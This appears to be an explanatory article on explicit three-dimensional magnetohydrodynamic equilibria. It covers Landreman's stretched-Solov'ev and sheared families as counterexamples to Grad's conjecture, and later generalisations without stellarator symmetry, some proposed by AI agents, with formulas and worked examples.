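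A third description, from ordinary mechanics, makes both families easier to follow. A point r(t) that moves along a field line with velocity B has acceleration r″ = −∇Q, which is Newton's law for a particle of unit mass in a potential Q. H is the particle's total energy, kinetic plus potential, and the pressure surfaces are surfaces of equal energy. Building an equilibrium means filling a ring-shaped region with orbits so that exactly one passes through each point and the flow preserves volume.

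### Stretching Solov'ev's field

Solov'ev's axisymmetric field, B₀ = (2Z/R, I/R, 1 − R²) in the order R, φ, Z, has an unusually simple tension. The vertical component 1 − R² depends only on R, and R changes at the rate 2Z/R along the field, so the vertical acceleration is −2R × 2Z/R = −4Z. There is no acceleration around the ring, because R times the toroidal field equals I, which is constant on each line. The radial acceleration is

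[2R²(1 − R²) − 4Z² − I²]/R³.

Substituting I² = 1 − (R² − 1)² − 4Z² reduces this to −R. In Cartesian coordinates the result is

(B₀·∇)B₀ = −(x, y, 4z), with Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2.

A point carried along by the field moves as if springs tied it to the centre of the machine, with the vertical spring four times as stiff as the horizontal ones.

Landreman's central idea is to stretch this field by different amounts in x and y. Choose a number ε between 0 and 1, and set a = √(1+ε) and b = √(1−ε). The matrix A = diag(a, b, 1) multiplies x by a and y by b and leaves z alone. Applying it to both the positions and the field vectors gives

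B(r) = A B₀(A⁻¹r).

Every field line of the new field is a stretched copy of an old one, with (x(t), y(t), z(t)) becoming (a·x(t), b·y(t), z(t)). The old lines satisfied x″ = −x, y″ = −y and z″ = −4z, and these equations still hold when each coordinate is multiplied by a constant. The tension at each point is therefore still −(x, y, 4z), with the same Q. In matrix form, the tension after stretching by A = diag(a, b, 1) is −ADA⁻¹r with D = diag(1, 1, 4), which equals −Dr because diagonal matrices commute.

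The divergence also stays at zero, because a uniform stretch multiplies every volume by the same factor ab, so a flow that preserved volume before still does. The stretched field is therefore an exact equilibrium for every ε in the range, however far it is from axisymmetry. The sum of the plasma pressure and the magnetic pressure equals a constant minus Q, so it remains axisymmetric even though neither pressure is.

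This would fail for almost any other axisymmetric field. The tension of an axisymmetric equilibrium is always −∇Q for some Q(R, Z). The stretch multiplies the x-component of the tension by a, but it multiplies the x-component of ∇Q by 1/a. The y-components differ in the same way, with b in place of a, and the z-components have no such factor. The stretched tension is therefore still a gradient only if each of its components depends on its own coordinate alone. For an axisymmetric field, this means Q must be a multiple of R² plus a function of Z, as it is for Solov'ev's field.

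For Q = R⁴/4, by contrast, the tension is −R²(x, y, 0) before the stretch and −s(x, y, 0) after it, where s = x²/a² + y²/b². The curl of this new force has the vertical component 2xy(1/b² − 1/a²). A pressure gradient has no curl, so no pressure could balance the force.

Written out with

s = x²/a² + y²/b²,  F = √(1 − (1 − s)² − 4z²),

the components of the new field are

B_x = [2zx − (a/b)Fy]/s

B_y = [2zy + (b/a)Fx]/s

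B_z = 1 − s.

The flux label and the pressure are

ψ = (x² + y² + 4z² + |B|² − 2 + ε²)/4,  p = p_a − 2ψ,

where p_a is the pressure on the magnetic axis. The formulas apply wherever the expression under the root in F is positive. Landreman chose the constants so that ψ is zero on the axis and reduces to Solov'ev's Ψ₀ when ε = 0.

### Field lines, surfaces and the magnetic axis

The spring equations can be solved by inspection. The coordinates x and y repeat after a time 2π and z after π, so every field line closes after one trip round the ring. Seen from above, each line is an ellipse centred on the origin. The circuit time is 2π on every line, as in Solov'ev's field, so the Hamada condition holds.

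Two constants, u and v, label the lines. The line with labels u and v is

x = a[(L + u/L) cos t + (v/L) sin t]

y = b[(L − u/L) sin t + (v/L) cos t]

z = v cos 2t − u sin 2t,

with L² = [1 + √(1 − 4(u² + v²))]/2. An oscillator of this kind conserves its energy in each direction separately, and the labels record how much there is:

x² + B_x² = a²(1 + 2u)

y² + B_y² = b²(1 − 2u)

4z² + B_z² = 4(u² + v²).

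Half the sum of the three is the total energy, H = 1 + 2εu + 2(u² + v²). In terms of the labels, the flux label is then

ψ = (u + ε/2)² + v².

Each point in a plane with coordinates u and v represents one closed field line. The lines of the stretched field fill a disc of radius 1/2 around the origin, and F, and with it the toroidal field, drops to zero at the disc's edge. The pressure surfaces are circles centred on the point u = −ε/2, v = 0. These circles must fit inside the disc, so the outermost surface ψ = δ must satisfy δ < (1 − ε)²/4, which leaves less room for plasma when the stretch is stronger.

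In Solov'ev's original field the circles are centred on the origin. So the stretch carries field lines to field lines, but it does not carry the old pressure surfaces to the new ones. This is possible because all the lines are closed loops, which can be bundled into nested tori in many ways, and the energy H selects a different bundling once ε is above zero. The old magnetic axis, for example, turns into an ellipse in the plane z = 0 and becomes an ordinary field line with ψ = ε²/4. The new axis is the line with u = −ε/2 and v = 0:

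(√(1−ε²) cos t, √(1−ε²) sin t, (ε/2) sin 2t).

The curve is a circle of radius √(1−ε²) when viewed from above, and it rises and falls twice per circuit, like the rim of a saddle.

Since ι counts turns around the axis, and the axis also moves up and down twice per circuit, the line's two oscillations in z don't by themselves show that ι = 2. Landreman instead follows a single line as ε grows from zero, keeping ψ fixed at a positive value. The line always closes after one toroidal circuit, so it makes a whole number of poloidal turns. That number could change only if the line touched the axis, which it cannot do because ψ is zero there. The number is 2 for Solov'ev's field, at ε = 0, so it is 2 for every ε.

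### The case ε = 1/2

With ε = 1/2, a² is 3/2 and b² is 1/2. The magnetic axis has radius √3/2 ≈ 0.866 and moves between heights of −0.25 and 0.25. At the point (0.866, 0, 0), the formulas give s = 0.5 and F = 0.866, and the field is

B = (0, 0.866, 0.5).

The derivative of the axis formula at t = 0 is the same vector, so the field is tangent to the axis, as it should be. At this point |B|² = 1, and ψ = (0.75 + 1 − 2 + 0.25)/4 = 0.

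The axis reaches its highest point, (0.612, 0.612, 0.25), an eighth of the way round. The field there is horizontal, B = (−0.612, 0.612, 0), with a strength of 0.866. The field strength on the axis therefore varies by about 15% around the ring, whereas in an axisymmetric machine it is constant.

Landreman ends the plasma at δ = 1/64, a quarter of the largest value allowed. The volume inside a surface is 2π²√(1−ε²)ψ, or about 0.267 for the whole plasma. A plain circular torus with a ring radius of 0.866 and a tube radius of 0.125, a ratio of about seven, has the same volume.

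If the pressure falls to zero at the boundary, its average over the volume is δ. The average of |B|² is 1 − ε²/2 + δ, or 57/64, and so

β = 2δ/(1 − ε²/2 + δ) = 2/57 ≈ 3.5%.

The unstretched field with the same δ has a beta of 2/65. Moving the boundary out towards the limit δ = 1/16 would raise the beta of the stretched field towards 2/15, or about 13%, so the solution does not rely on the pressure being small. The units are arbitrary, but if one unit of field is 5 tesla, the pressure on the axis in the δ = 1/64 case is about 6 atmospheres.

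### A field that turns with height

Grad's main argument concerns fields with shear, so the first family does not affect it. Landreman's second family has shear, and most of its field lines do not close.

It is convenient here to write the horizontal position as one complex number, ω = x + iy, and the horizontal field as another, B_x + iB_y. Landreman assumed that

B_x + iB_y = e^(−iλz) W(x, y),

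where λ is a positive constant and W is a complex function still to be found. Multiplying a complex number by e^(−iλz) rotates it without changing its size. Above any given point of the horizontal plane, the horizontal field thus has the same strength at every height, and its direction turns steadily by λ radians per unit of height. Each component varies sinusoidally with z. The vertical component then follows from the requirement of zero divergence.

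As Issan and colleagues explain, this assumption reduces force balance in three dimensions to an equation for W in two. The horizontal part of the tension turns out to be the gradient of |W|²/2 whatever W is. For the whole tension to be a gradient, the vertical part must then depend on z alone. Treat ω and its complex conjugate ω̄ as independent variables, with subscripts for derivatives. The vertical part depends only on z if

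W W_ωω − (W_ω)² = 1/4

and W_ωω̄ is a real multiple of W.

With ω̄ held fixed, the first condition is an ordinary differential equation in ω, and W = i sin(Kω + c)/(2K) solves it. Here K may depend on ω̄. The second condition restricts that dependence, and K² = ω̄² + ε satisfies it for any constant ε, since W_ωω̄ is then −|ω|²W. Landreman's solution is

K = ω̄√(1 + ε/ω̄²),  Ξ = ωK + π/2 − S,  W = i sin Ξ/(2K),

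with the vertical field, flux label and pressure

B_z = (1/λ) Re(e^(−iλz) cos Ξ)

ψ = [sin²(λz) + λ²B_z²]/2

p = p_a − ψ/λ².

The three parameters ε, S and λ are positive, and ε may exceed 1 in this family.

Elliptic coordinates show what the surfaces look like. Let x = f cos ζ and y = g sin ζ, where the semi-axes f and g satisfy fg = σ and g² − f² = ε. Each value of σ gives an ellipse with foci at (0, ±√ε), and ζ runs once around it. Multiplying out gives

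ωK = σ + iν, with ν = (ε/2) sin 2ζ,

and the vertical field becomes

λB_z = −sin(σ − S) cosh ν cos λz − cos(σ − S) sinh ν sin λz.

On the magnetic axis ψ is zero, so sin λz and B_z both vanish. This gives z = 0 and σ = S, which describe a flat ellipse. As ε tends to zero, the ellipse becomes a circle of radius √S and the field becomes axisymmetric. The formulas break down only on the segment between the two foci, which lies in the hole of the ring.

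Landreman's numerical example has ε = 2 and S = 1, with the boundary at δ = 1/200. The semi-axes of the magnetic axis are 0.644 and 1.554, so the ring is nearly two and a half times as long as it is wide. The field strength on the axis rises from 0.32 at the points nearest the centre to 0.78 at the farthest points. The plasma is thinner where the field is stronger, with its width in the plane z = 0 shrinking from about 0.11 to 0.045. The parameter λ sets the height of the plasma and the size of the pressure. With λ = 1 and zero pressure at the boundary, the average beta is about 1.8%, and it falls as λ increases.

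### How the second family meets the Hamada condition

The vertical motion along a field line explains how this family gets past the rational surfaces. The vertical tension is −sin(2λz)/(2λ), so a point moving with velocity B satisfies

(2λz)″ = −sin(2λz).

This is the equation of a pendulum whose angle is 2λz. It does not involve x or y, so the vertical motion is independent of the horizontal motion. The pendulum's energy is ψ/λ², up to the choice of units, because the horizontal kinetic energy |W|²/2 cancels the horizontal part of Q. Every line on a given flux surface therefore swings with the same amplitude.

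One full swing of the pendulum is one poloidal turn around the magnetic axis. If χ is a poloidal angle defined by λB_z = −√(2ψ) cos χ and sin λz = −√(2ψ) sin χ, it advances at the rate √(1 − 2ψ sin²χ). A full turn takes the time

P(ψ) = ∫ dχ/√(1 − 2ψ sin²χ),

with χ running from 0 to 2π. As for any pendulum, the period depends on the amplitude. It has nothing to do with where on the surface the line starts or how fast it travels round the ring.

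The toroidal motion is less regular, because it depends on ζ as well as on χ, and Landreman has to compute ι numerically away from the axis. On the axis itself there is a simple integral:

ι(0) = √(4S² + ε²) × the average of 1/cosh ν over one circuit.

For ε = 2 and S = 1, the square root is 2.828 and the average is 0.8085, so ι(0) ≈ 2.2869. At the boundary, ι rises to about 2.2878. Neither value of ι depends on λ.

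That is very weak shear, a change of less than 0.1%, but the plasma still contains infinitely many rational surfaces. The fraction with the smallest denominator between the two values is 167/73. A field line on the corresponding surface closes after 73 trips the long way around the plasma and 167 the short way.

On a surface where ι = m/n in lowest terms, a closed field line makes m poloidal turns, and one circuit takes time mP(ψ). This is about 1,050 for the 167/73 surface, compared with 2π for each line in the first family. Every line on the surface takes the same time, so the Hamada condition holds. Issan and colleagues write out the integral for this time in their generalised family and confirm the condition on all rational surfaces.

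The infinitely many conditions in Grad's argument thus all follow from the single fact that a pendulum's period depends only on its energy. The pressure gradient does not have to vanish on any of these surfaces, and the current stays finite near them because it is the curl of a field that the formulas show to be smooth. The ripple that would drive a large current vanishes where its small divisor, mι − n, is zero (m and n now label the ripple).

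The pendulum also resolves Grad's original objection, which concerned the equation B·∇τ = 1 on field lines that never close. In this family, τ is the time elapsed in the swing. It depends only on χ and ψ and increases by P(ψ) with each poloidal turn, whether or not the line closes.

### The versions of Grad's conjecture

Both of Landreman's families are counterexamples to Grad's 1985 statement that asymmetric equilibria do not come in families that depend smoothly on a parameter. Each family depends smoothly on ε, and its field continuously becomes axisymmetric as ε decreases to zero.

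The version that Constantin and colleagues formulated also fails. Both families consist of smooth fields with nested pressure surfaces and no outside force. The solutions are not isolated, and the field is not zero anywhere, even on the axis. The conjecture allows three symmetries. A magnetic axis that is a saddle-shaped curve or an ellipse rules out axisymmetry, and a finite ring cannot have helical symmetry.

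The saddle-shaped axis of the first family has two mirror planes, x = y and x = −y, but the pressure is not symmetric about them. For ε = 1/2, the point (0.95, 0, 0) has ψ ≈ 0.003 and lies inside the plasma, which ends at ψ = δ = 1/64 ≈ 0.016. Its mirror images, (0, 0.95, 0) and (0, −0.95, 0), have ψ ≈ 0.023 and lie outside. The second family has no mirror plane, because a theorem of Perrella that Gómez-Serrano and colleagues cite shows that one would force every field line to close, and most lines in this family do not.

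de Lacy and Sato and Enciso and colleagues both accept the two families as counterexamples. Since neither family has a continuous symmetry, they also contradict the versions of the conjecture that demand one.

The stricter version proposed by Drivas and colleagues requires field lines that wind densely over almost every surface. The first family is not relevant to it because all its lines close, but the second family contradicts it. By Arnold's theorem, the lines on each surface in the second family are either all closed or all dense, and they are dense wherever ι is irrational. In this family ι is a nonconstant analytic function of ψ, so it can equal any given fraction on only finitely many surfaces. The surfaces with rational ι are therefore countable and together occupy zero volume. The equilibria also vary smoothly with three parameters, so they are not the isolated exceptions that this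 version would allow.

Grad's vaguer remark of 1967, that a *general* class of smooth toroidal equilibria is very unlikely, is harder to dismiss. Apart from the size of the plasma, the first family has one adjustable number and the second has three. Landreman's formulas determine the boundary, whereas in the Grad–Shafranov equation the boundary and two functions can be chosen freely. The formulas do not show whether smooth equilibria exist for most of the shapes that a stellarator designer might want, or only for exceptional ones.

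De Lacy and Sato consider another version of the claim, that such an equilibrium must have some symmetry, even if only under a single half-turn. Neither family disproves this version. Landreman's fields are unchanged by a half-turn about the vertical axis, which gives them two field periods. They also have stellarator symmetry, which involves a half-turn about a horizontal axis.

Landreman calls it reassuring for stellarators to know with certainty that strongly asymmetric equilibria with perfect flux surfaces can exist. He said he had not found solutions with other numbers of field periods, with a constant irrational ι, or without stellarator symmetry. He also raised questions about fields with no current across the field lines, including vacuum fields, and about exact quasisymmetry, a property of the field strength that keeps individual particles confined.

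## Stellarator symmetry and the October 2026 solutions

Both of Landreman's families have stellarator symmetry, a symmetry under a half-turn about a horizontal axis. Almost every stellarator design has it. Landreman suggested breaking this symmetry in later work, because formulas without it would help to test numerical codes. In October, Issan and colleagues generalised each family by adding one parameter, following proposals by a team of Gemini 4 agents. Setting the parameter to zero gives the September solution, and any other value breaks the symmetry.

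### A half-turn and a change of sign

A half-turn about the x-axis takes the point (x, y, z) to (x, −y, −z). Call this map S. An equilibrium has stellarator symmetry if, at every position r,

B(Sr) = −S B(r) and ψ(Sr) = ψ(r).

B_x has opposite values at the two points, while B_y and B_z have equal values. Turning the whole field over therefore gives the same field lines with their directions reversed. This reversal preserves force balance. *MRX* (2025), a paper on an equilibrium solver, explains that the current reverses along with the field, so the force J×B and the pressure stay the same.

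The minus sign is needed because a half-turn about a horizontal axis turns a field that runs anticlockwise around the ring, seen from above, into one that runs clockwise. Without the minus sign, the field on the x-axis would have to point along that axis, which is impossible for a field that always advances around the ring. With it, the rule gives B_x = 0 on the x-axis, so field lines cross it at right angles.

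In cylindrical coordinates, S takes (R, φ, z) to (R, −φ, −z), so the vertical slice of the plasma at −φ is the slice at φ turned upside down. The slice at φ = 0 is therefore symmetric about the midplane. If the device also has N field periods, the slice at φ = 180°/N is symmetric too.

With two field periods, the slices at 0° and 90° are up–down symmetric, and the slices at 45° and 135° are upside-down copies of each other. The saddle-shaped magnetic axis of Landreman's first family fits this pattern. For ε = 1/2, the axis is at z = 0 at 0° and 90°, z = 0.25 at 45°, and z = −0.25 at 135°.

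Half a field period determines the entire geometry. Wendelstein 7-X has five field periods, so a 36° wedge of its ideal design determines the other 324°.

### Other symmetries of a ring

Several other symmetries are easy to confuse with stellarator symmetry. *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* gives the rules for three of them in cylindrical components, and axisymmetry can be written the same way.

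| Symmetry | Map | Components that change sign | Effect on vertical slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axisymmetry | φ → φ + any angle | none | All slices are identical |
| N field periods | φ → φ + 360°/N | none | The sequence of slices repeats N times |
| Reflection in the vertical plane φ = 0 | φ → −φ | B_R and B_z | The slices at φ and −φ are identical |
| Stellarator symmetry | φ → −φ, z → −z | B_R | The slice at −φ is the slice at φ upside down |

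de Lacy and Sato cover all of these cases with a single rule, B(Gr) = ηO B(r). Here G is any rigid motion, O is its rotation or reflection part, and η is either 1 or −1. For axisymmetry and field periods η is 1, and for the other two rows it is −1.

Axisymmetry does not guarantee stellarator symmetry. A tokamak plasma that is wider at the bottom than at the top looks the same after any rotation about its vertical axis, but not after being turned over. Having field periods does not guarantee stellarator symmetry either, since each period can be lopsided in the same way.

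The difference between a half-turn and a reflection matters for confinement because it affects which rotational transforms are possible. A reflection turns a right-handed screw into a left-handed one. If a field equals its own mirror image, up to a reversal of the field's direction, its rotational transform ι must equal −ι, so ι is either zero or infinite. A half-turn preserves handedness, so stellarator symmetry allows any rotational transform.

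According to *An Introduction to Stellarators*, the symmetry does not in itself help confinement. Designers assume it partly to save computation. A code describes a flux surface by writing R and z as sums of sines and cosines in the poloidal and toroidal angles. With stellarator symmetry, R needs only cosines and z only sines, which halves the number of terms.

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had already proved that smooth equilibria without stellarator symmetry exist. Finding an explicit field with a finite rotational transform was still an open problem.

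### Tilting Solov'ev's field

Landreman's first family starts from the axisymmetric function Ψ₀ = (R² − 1)²/4 + Z², which does not change when Z changes sign, and stretches the resulting field in x and y. Issan and colleagues add a term that is odd in Z before they apply the stretch. Their formulas correspond to the starting function

Ψ = Ψ₀ + τ₀R²Z, with −1 < τ₀ < 1.

The new term satisfies the Grad–Shafranov equation with zero on the right-hand side, because its second derivative in R is 2Z, the first-derivative term contributes −2Z, and its second derivative in Z is zero. *Shape effects on the Shafranov shift of Solov'ev equilibria with prescribed boundaries* (2026) explains that such terms carry no toroidal current and only add a poloidal vacuum field. That paper considers only up–down symmetric plasmas, so it uses only even powers of Z.

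Here the added field is (τ₀x, τ₀y, −2τ₀z), like the field midway between two coaxial coils with opposite currents. The constants p′ = −2 and II′ = −2 are unchanged, and I becomes √(1 − 4Ψ).

The variable X = (R² − 1)/2, which turned Solov'ev's egg-shaped cross-sections into circles, now gives

Ψ = X² + Z² + 2τ₀XZ + τ₀Z.

Curves of constant Ψ are ellipses whose long axes are tilted at 45° in the X–Z plane. When τ₀ is positive, the long axes slope downwards in the outward direction. At τ₀ = 1/2, each ellipse is √3 times as long as it is wide. At τ₀ = ±1, the ellipses would open into parabolas and no longer enclose a plasma, which explains the limits on τ₀.

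The stretch works only if each component of the magnetic tension depends on its own coordinate alone. It is not obvious that the tilted field still has this property, because the new term mixes R and Z. The vertical component of the field is now 1 − R² − 2τ₀Z. For a point moving with velocity B, R² changes at the rate 4Z + 2τ₀R², and Z changes at the rate 1 − R² − 2τ₀Z. The vertical acceleration is therefore

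−(4Z + 2τ₀R²) − 2τ₀(1 − R² − 2τ₀Z) = −4(1 − τ₀²)Z − 2τ₀.

The two terms in R² cancel. A similar calculation gives a horizontal acceleration of −(1 − τ₀²)R towards the vertical axis, and none around the ring. With Ω = √(1 − τ₀²), the tension is

(B·∇)B = −Ω²(x, y, 4z) − (0, 0, 2τ₀).

In the mechanical picture, the springs of Landreman's first family are weaker by the factor Ω², and a constant vertical force acts as well. For positive τ₀ it pulls downwards, like a weight hung on the vertical spring. The height at which the spring balances the weight is

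z_c = −τ₀/(2Ω²).

A horizontal stretch has no effect on a constant vertical force, and it leaves the spring forces unchanged for the same reason as before. The tension of the stretched field is therefore still a gradient, −∇Q, with

Q = (Ω²/2)(x² + y² + 4z²) + 2τ₀z.

The stretch factors are a = √(1+ε) and b = √(1−ε), as in the September solution, and s = x²/a² + y²/b². The root changes to

F = √(1 − (1 − s)² − 4z² − 4τ₀sz),

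and the field, flux label and pressure are

B_x = [(2z + τ₀s)x − (a/b)Fy]/s

B_y = [(2z + τ₀s)y + (b/a)Fx]/s

B_z = 1 − s − 2τ₀z

ψ = (Ω²/2)[Q + |B|²/2 − 1 + τ₀²/(2Ω²) + Ω²ε²/2]

p = p_a − 2ψ/Ω².

The formulas hold where the expression under the root in F is positive. The pressure is a constant minus Q + |B|²/2, as force balance requires. The constants in ψ make ψ zero on the magnetic axis.

### Field lines and the rotational transform

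The spring equations again give every field line explicitly. Let t be an angle that increases by 2π during one circuit, which takes the time 2π/Ω. The line with labels u and v is

x = (a/Ω)[(L + u/L) cos t + (v/L) sin t]

y = (b/Ω)[(L − u/L) sin t + (v/L) cos t]

z = z_c + [v cos(2t + γ) − u sin(2t + γ)]/Ω²,

where γ = arcsin τ₀ and L depends on u and v as it did in the September solution. The new parameter therefore enlarges the lines by 1/Ω horizontally and 1/Ω² vertically, shifts them by z_c, and moves the vertical oscillation out of step with the horizontal one by the phase γ.

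Every field line closes after one trip around the ring, and every circuit takes the same time, so the Hamada condition holds. The lines also never reverse direction around the ring, because xB_y − yB_x, which is R times the toroidal field, equals abF, and F is positive throughout the plasma.

Landreman's argument for ι = 2 also applies here, with τ₀ as the quantity that varies. As τ₀ moves away from zero, a field line with a fixed positive ψ never meets the magnetic axis, so its number of poloidal turns stays at 2.

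The line also stays inside the region where the formulas are valid. In the plane of labels, the flux surfaces are circles around the magnetic axis:

ψ = (u + Ω²ε/2)² + v².

They must fit inside a disc of radius 1/2 around the origin, which requires ψ < (1 − Ω²ε)²/4. A larger |τ₀| makes Ω smaller, which moves the magnetic axis towards the centre of the disc and leaves more room around the axis.

### The case ε = τ₀ = 1/2

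Putting u = −Ω²ε/2 and v = 0 gives the magnetic axis,

(A_x cos t, A_y sin t, z_c + (ε/2) sin(2t + γ)),

with

A_x² = (1 + ε)(1 − Ω²ε)/Ω², A_y² = (1 − ε)(1 + Ω²ε)/Ω².

For ε = τ₀ = 1/2, Ω² is 3/4 and γ is 30°. The table compares this case with the September solution for the same ε. In both, the plasma ends at ψ = δ = 1/64, where the pressure falls to zero.

| Quantity | τ₀ = 0 | τ₀ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
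| Centre of the vertical oscillation, z_c | 0 | −1/3 |
| Semi-axes of the magnetic axis, seen from above | 0.866 and 0.866 | 1.118 and 0.957 |
| Lowest and highest points of the magnetic axis | −0.250 and 0.250 | −0.583 and −0.083 |
| Time for one circuit of a field line | 6.28 | 7.26 |
| Plasma volume | 0.267 | 0.411 |
| Pressure on the magnetic axis | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Volume-averaged beta | 3.5% | 4.5% |
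| Upper limit on δ | 0.0625 | 0.0977 |

The magnetic axis is still saddle-shaped, but seen from above it is an ellipse instead of a circle, and the whole curve lies below z = 0. Its point at t = 0 is (1.118, 0, −0.208). There the formulas give s = 0.833, F = 1.070 and

B = (0, 0.829, 0.375),

which is tangent to the curve, and ψ comes out as zero.

The volume is 2π²√(1−ε²)δ/Ω³, so it grows by the factor 1/Ω³, or about 1.54. Beta is

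β = (2δ/Ω²)/(1 − Ω²ε²/2 + δ/Ω²),

which is exactly 4/89 for τ₀ = 1/2 and 2/57 for τ₀ = 0. Issan and colleagues find that both quantities rise steadily with |τ₀|.

Beta rises mainly because the comparison keeps the label δ fixed, and the same δ corresponds to a pressure one-third higher when τ₀ = 1/2. The average of |B|² rises by only about 4%, so the increase in beta reflects the higher pressure and is not evidence of better confinement. As δ approaches its upper limit in each case, beta approaches about 25% for τ₀ = 1/2 and 13% for τ₀ = 0. These limits only mark where the formulas stop giving nested surfaces, not whether the plasma would be stable.

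### Ruling out every horizontal axis

Replacing (x, y, z) with (x, −y, −z) changes B_z from 1 − s − 2τ₀z to 1 − s + 2τ₀z. Issan and colleagues use this to show that the rule for stellarator symmetry fails when τ₀ is not zero. The test is correct for a half-turn about the x-axis, but a symmetric device lowered by a third of a unit would also fail it, despite still having stellarator symmetry about a horizontal line at z = −1/3. The new equilibrium is centred at exactly that height, so showing that it lacks stellarator symmetry requires ruling out the other horizontal lines too.

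The shape of the magnetic axis settles whether the October 2026 solutions have stellarator symmetry. De Lacy and Sato show that, because of force balance, any symmetry of the field also preserves the pressure. The pressure gradient is zero only on the magnetic axis, so a symmetry must map the axis to itself.

Seen from above, a half-turn about a horizontal line looks like a reflection in that line. An ellipse with unequal semi-axes has only two lines of reflection symmetry, its long and short axes, so the line of the half-turn must run directly above or below the x-axis or the y-axis. It must also lie at the height z_c, because the half-turn swaps the highest and lowest points of the curve.

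Now consider the end of the long axis, at t = 0. A half-turn about the line along x leaves this point's horizontal position alone and reverses its height relative to z_c. The magnetic axis would thus have to be exactly at z_c there. Its actual height is

z_c + (ε/2) sin γ = z_c + ετ₀/2,

which is 0.125 above z_c in the worked case. At the end of the short axis, where t = 90°, the curve is 0.125 below z_c, so the line along y fails as well. No horizontal line works unless ε or τ₀ is zero.

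This argument requires both the phase and the elliptical outline. If the magnetic axis were a circle seen from above, a phase of γ would only rotate the saddle and its half-turn axes by γ/2 about the vertical axis. The ellipse prevents this by fixing the directions in which a half-turn axis could lie. The squares of its semi-axes differ by 2ετ₀²/Ω², which is positive whenever both parameters are nonzero.

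The broken pattern is also visible in the height of the magnetic axis at equally spaced angles. At φ = 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the heights are 0, 0.25, 0 and −0.25 for τ₀ = 0. For τ₀ = 1/2, the heights relative to z_c at the same angles are 0.125, 0.195, −0.125 and −0.233. The flux surfaces around the axis also tilt, so the slices that were up–down symmetric no longer are.

The half-turn about the x-axis still maps the equilibrium with parameter τ₀ to the one with −τ₀, with the field reversed. Volume and beta therefore depend only on the magnitude of τ₀.

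### A complex constant in the sheared family

Landreman's second family describes a horizontal field that turns steadily with height,

B_x + iB_y = e^(−iλz) W, with W = i sin Ξ/(2K).

The differential equation for W leaves a constant of integration, which Landreman took to be real. Issan and colleagues allow it to be complex, which changes Ξ to

Ξ = ωK + π/2 − S + iτ₁,

where τ₁ can be any real number. The formulas for B_z, ψ and p keep their form, as does Q = −|W|²/2 + sin²(λz)/(2λ²).

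Both of Landreman's conditions on W still hold. The first becomes (sin²Ξ + cos²Ξ)/4 = 1/4, which is true for complex Ξ as well as real Ξ. In the second, W_ωω̄ is still −|ω|²W, because adding a constant to Ξ does not change its derivatives. The tension therefore remains a gradient for every τ₁.

In the elliptic coordinates σ and ζ, the product ωK is σ + iν, with ν = (ε/2) sin 2ζ. The extra term simply adds τ₁ to the imaginary part, so Landreman's formula for the vertical field still holds with ν replaced by

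ν̃ = (ε/2) sin 2ζ + τ₁.

The magnetic axis is still at z = 0 and σ = S, so it is the same flat ellipse for every τ₁. Issan and colleagues plot an example with ε = 1.2 and S = 1.4, in which the ellipse has semi-axes of 0.961 and 1.457.

The surfaces around the axis do change. Let ξ = σ − S, which is zero on the axis and grows outwards. For small ξ and z, the flux label is approximately

ψ ≈ ½ cosh²ν̃ [ξ² + (λz)² + 2ξλz tanh ν̃].

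The bracket has the same form as the quadratic part of the tilted Solov'ev function, with tanh ν̃ in place of τ₀. In coordinates ξ and λz, each cross-section is an ellipse tilted at 45°, and its length is e^|ν̃| times its width. The sign of ν̃ determines the direction of the tilt.

When τ₁ = 0, ν̃ is zero at ζ = 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the cross-sections do not lean at these four positions. They lean in opposite directions on either side of each one, as stellarator symmetry requires. A nonzero τ₁ makes the cross-sections lean at all four positions. If |τ₁| exceeds ε/2, ν̃ never changes sign, and the cross-sections lean the same way all round the ring.

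The proof that the symmetry is broken is shorter here because the magnetic axis stays in the plane z = 0. A half-turn about a horizontal line at any other height would move the axis out of that plane, so a vertical shift cannot explain the asymmetry. The ellipse again leaves only the x-axis and the y-axis as candidates for the line of symmetry. Symmetry under a half-turn about the x-axis would require an up–down symmetric slice at ζ = 0°, and about the y-axis, one at ζ = 90°. At both positions ν̃ equals τ₁, so the slices lean and break the symmetry unless τ₁ is zero.

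### How the transform and the shear change

The lean also affects how quickly the field lines wind. On the magnetic axis, Landreman's formula for the rotational transform ι(0) still holds if ν̃ replaces ν. For ε = 1.2 and S = 1.4, ι(0) is about 2.80 when τ₁ = 0, 2.56 when τ₁ = 0.5 and 1.99 when τ₁ = 1. The sign of τ₁ makes no difference, because a half-turn about the x-axis again exchanges the solutions with τ₁ and −τ₁.

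Away from the axis there is no closed formula for ι, so Issan and colleagues follow field lines numerically. Near τ₁ = 0, they find that ι rises from the axis to the edge at δ = 0.14. At larger |τ₁| it falls instead, so the magnetic shear changes sign. The equation for a field line helps to explain the reversal. If χ is the poloidal angle,

dχ/dζ = [√(4σ² + ε²) + ε cos 2ζ] √(1 − 2ψ sin²χ)/√(cosh²ν̃ − 2ψ).

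Moving outwards increases ψ. This reduces √(1 − 2ψ sin²χ), which slows the poloidal winding, but it also reduces the denominator, which speeds the winding up. Close to the magnetic axis, the relative speed-up from the denominator is ψ/cosh²ν̃, which equals ψ where ν̃ = 0 but only 0.42ψ where ν̃ = 1. Increasing |τ₁| therefore weakens the effect that makes ι rise outwards but leaves the slowing factor unchanged. This is only part of the explanation, because the changing distance σ also contributes.

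Volume and beta shrink as |τ₁| grows, unlike in the ι = 2 family. For a thin plasma, the volume is 2π²δ/λ times the average of 1/cosh ν̃ that appears in ι(0). From τ₁ = 0 to τ₁ = 1, both the volume and the transform on the axis fall by about 29%. Issan and colleagues attribute the fall in beta to the stronger magnetic field that comes with the compressed cross-sections.

The Hamada condition still holds on every rational surface. The vertical motion along a field line follows the same pendulum equation as in the September solution, because τ₁ does not appear in the part of Q that depends explicitly on z. So for a given ψ and number of poloidal turns, the time for a full circuit doesn't depend on τ₁ or any of the other parameters.

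### The remaining half-turn

Both October families are unchanged by a half-turn about the vertical axis, which takes (x, y, z) to (−x, −y, z). In the ι = 2 family, s and F depend on x and y only through x² and y², so B_x and B_y change sign and B_z does not, which is how the half-turn rotates a vector. In the sheared family, the half-turn adds 180° to ζ, which does not change sin 2ζ or, therefore, ν̃. Both families therefore have two field periods, like the September solutions.

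Issan and colleagues conclude that smooth, explicit equilibria with a finite rotational transform do not depend on stellarator symmetry, and their formulas establish this. The formulas do not show that such equilibria can exist without any symmetry. De Lacy and Sato took up that question in November by removing the remaining half-turn symmetry.

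## What the AI systems did and what the researchers did

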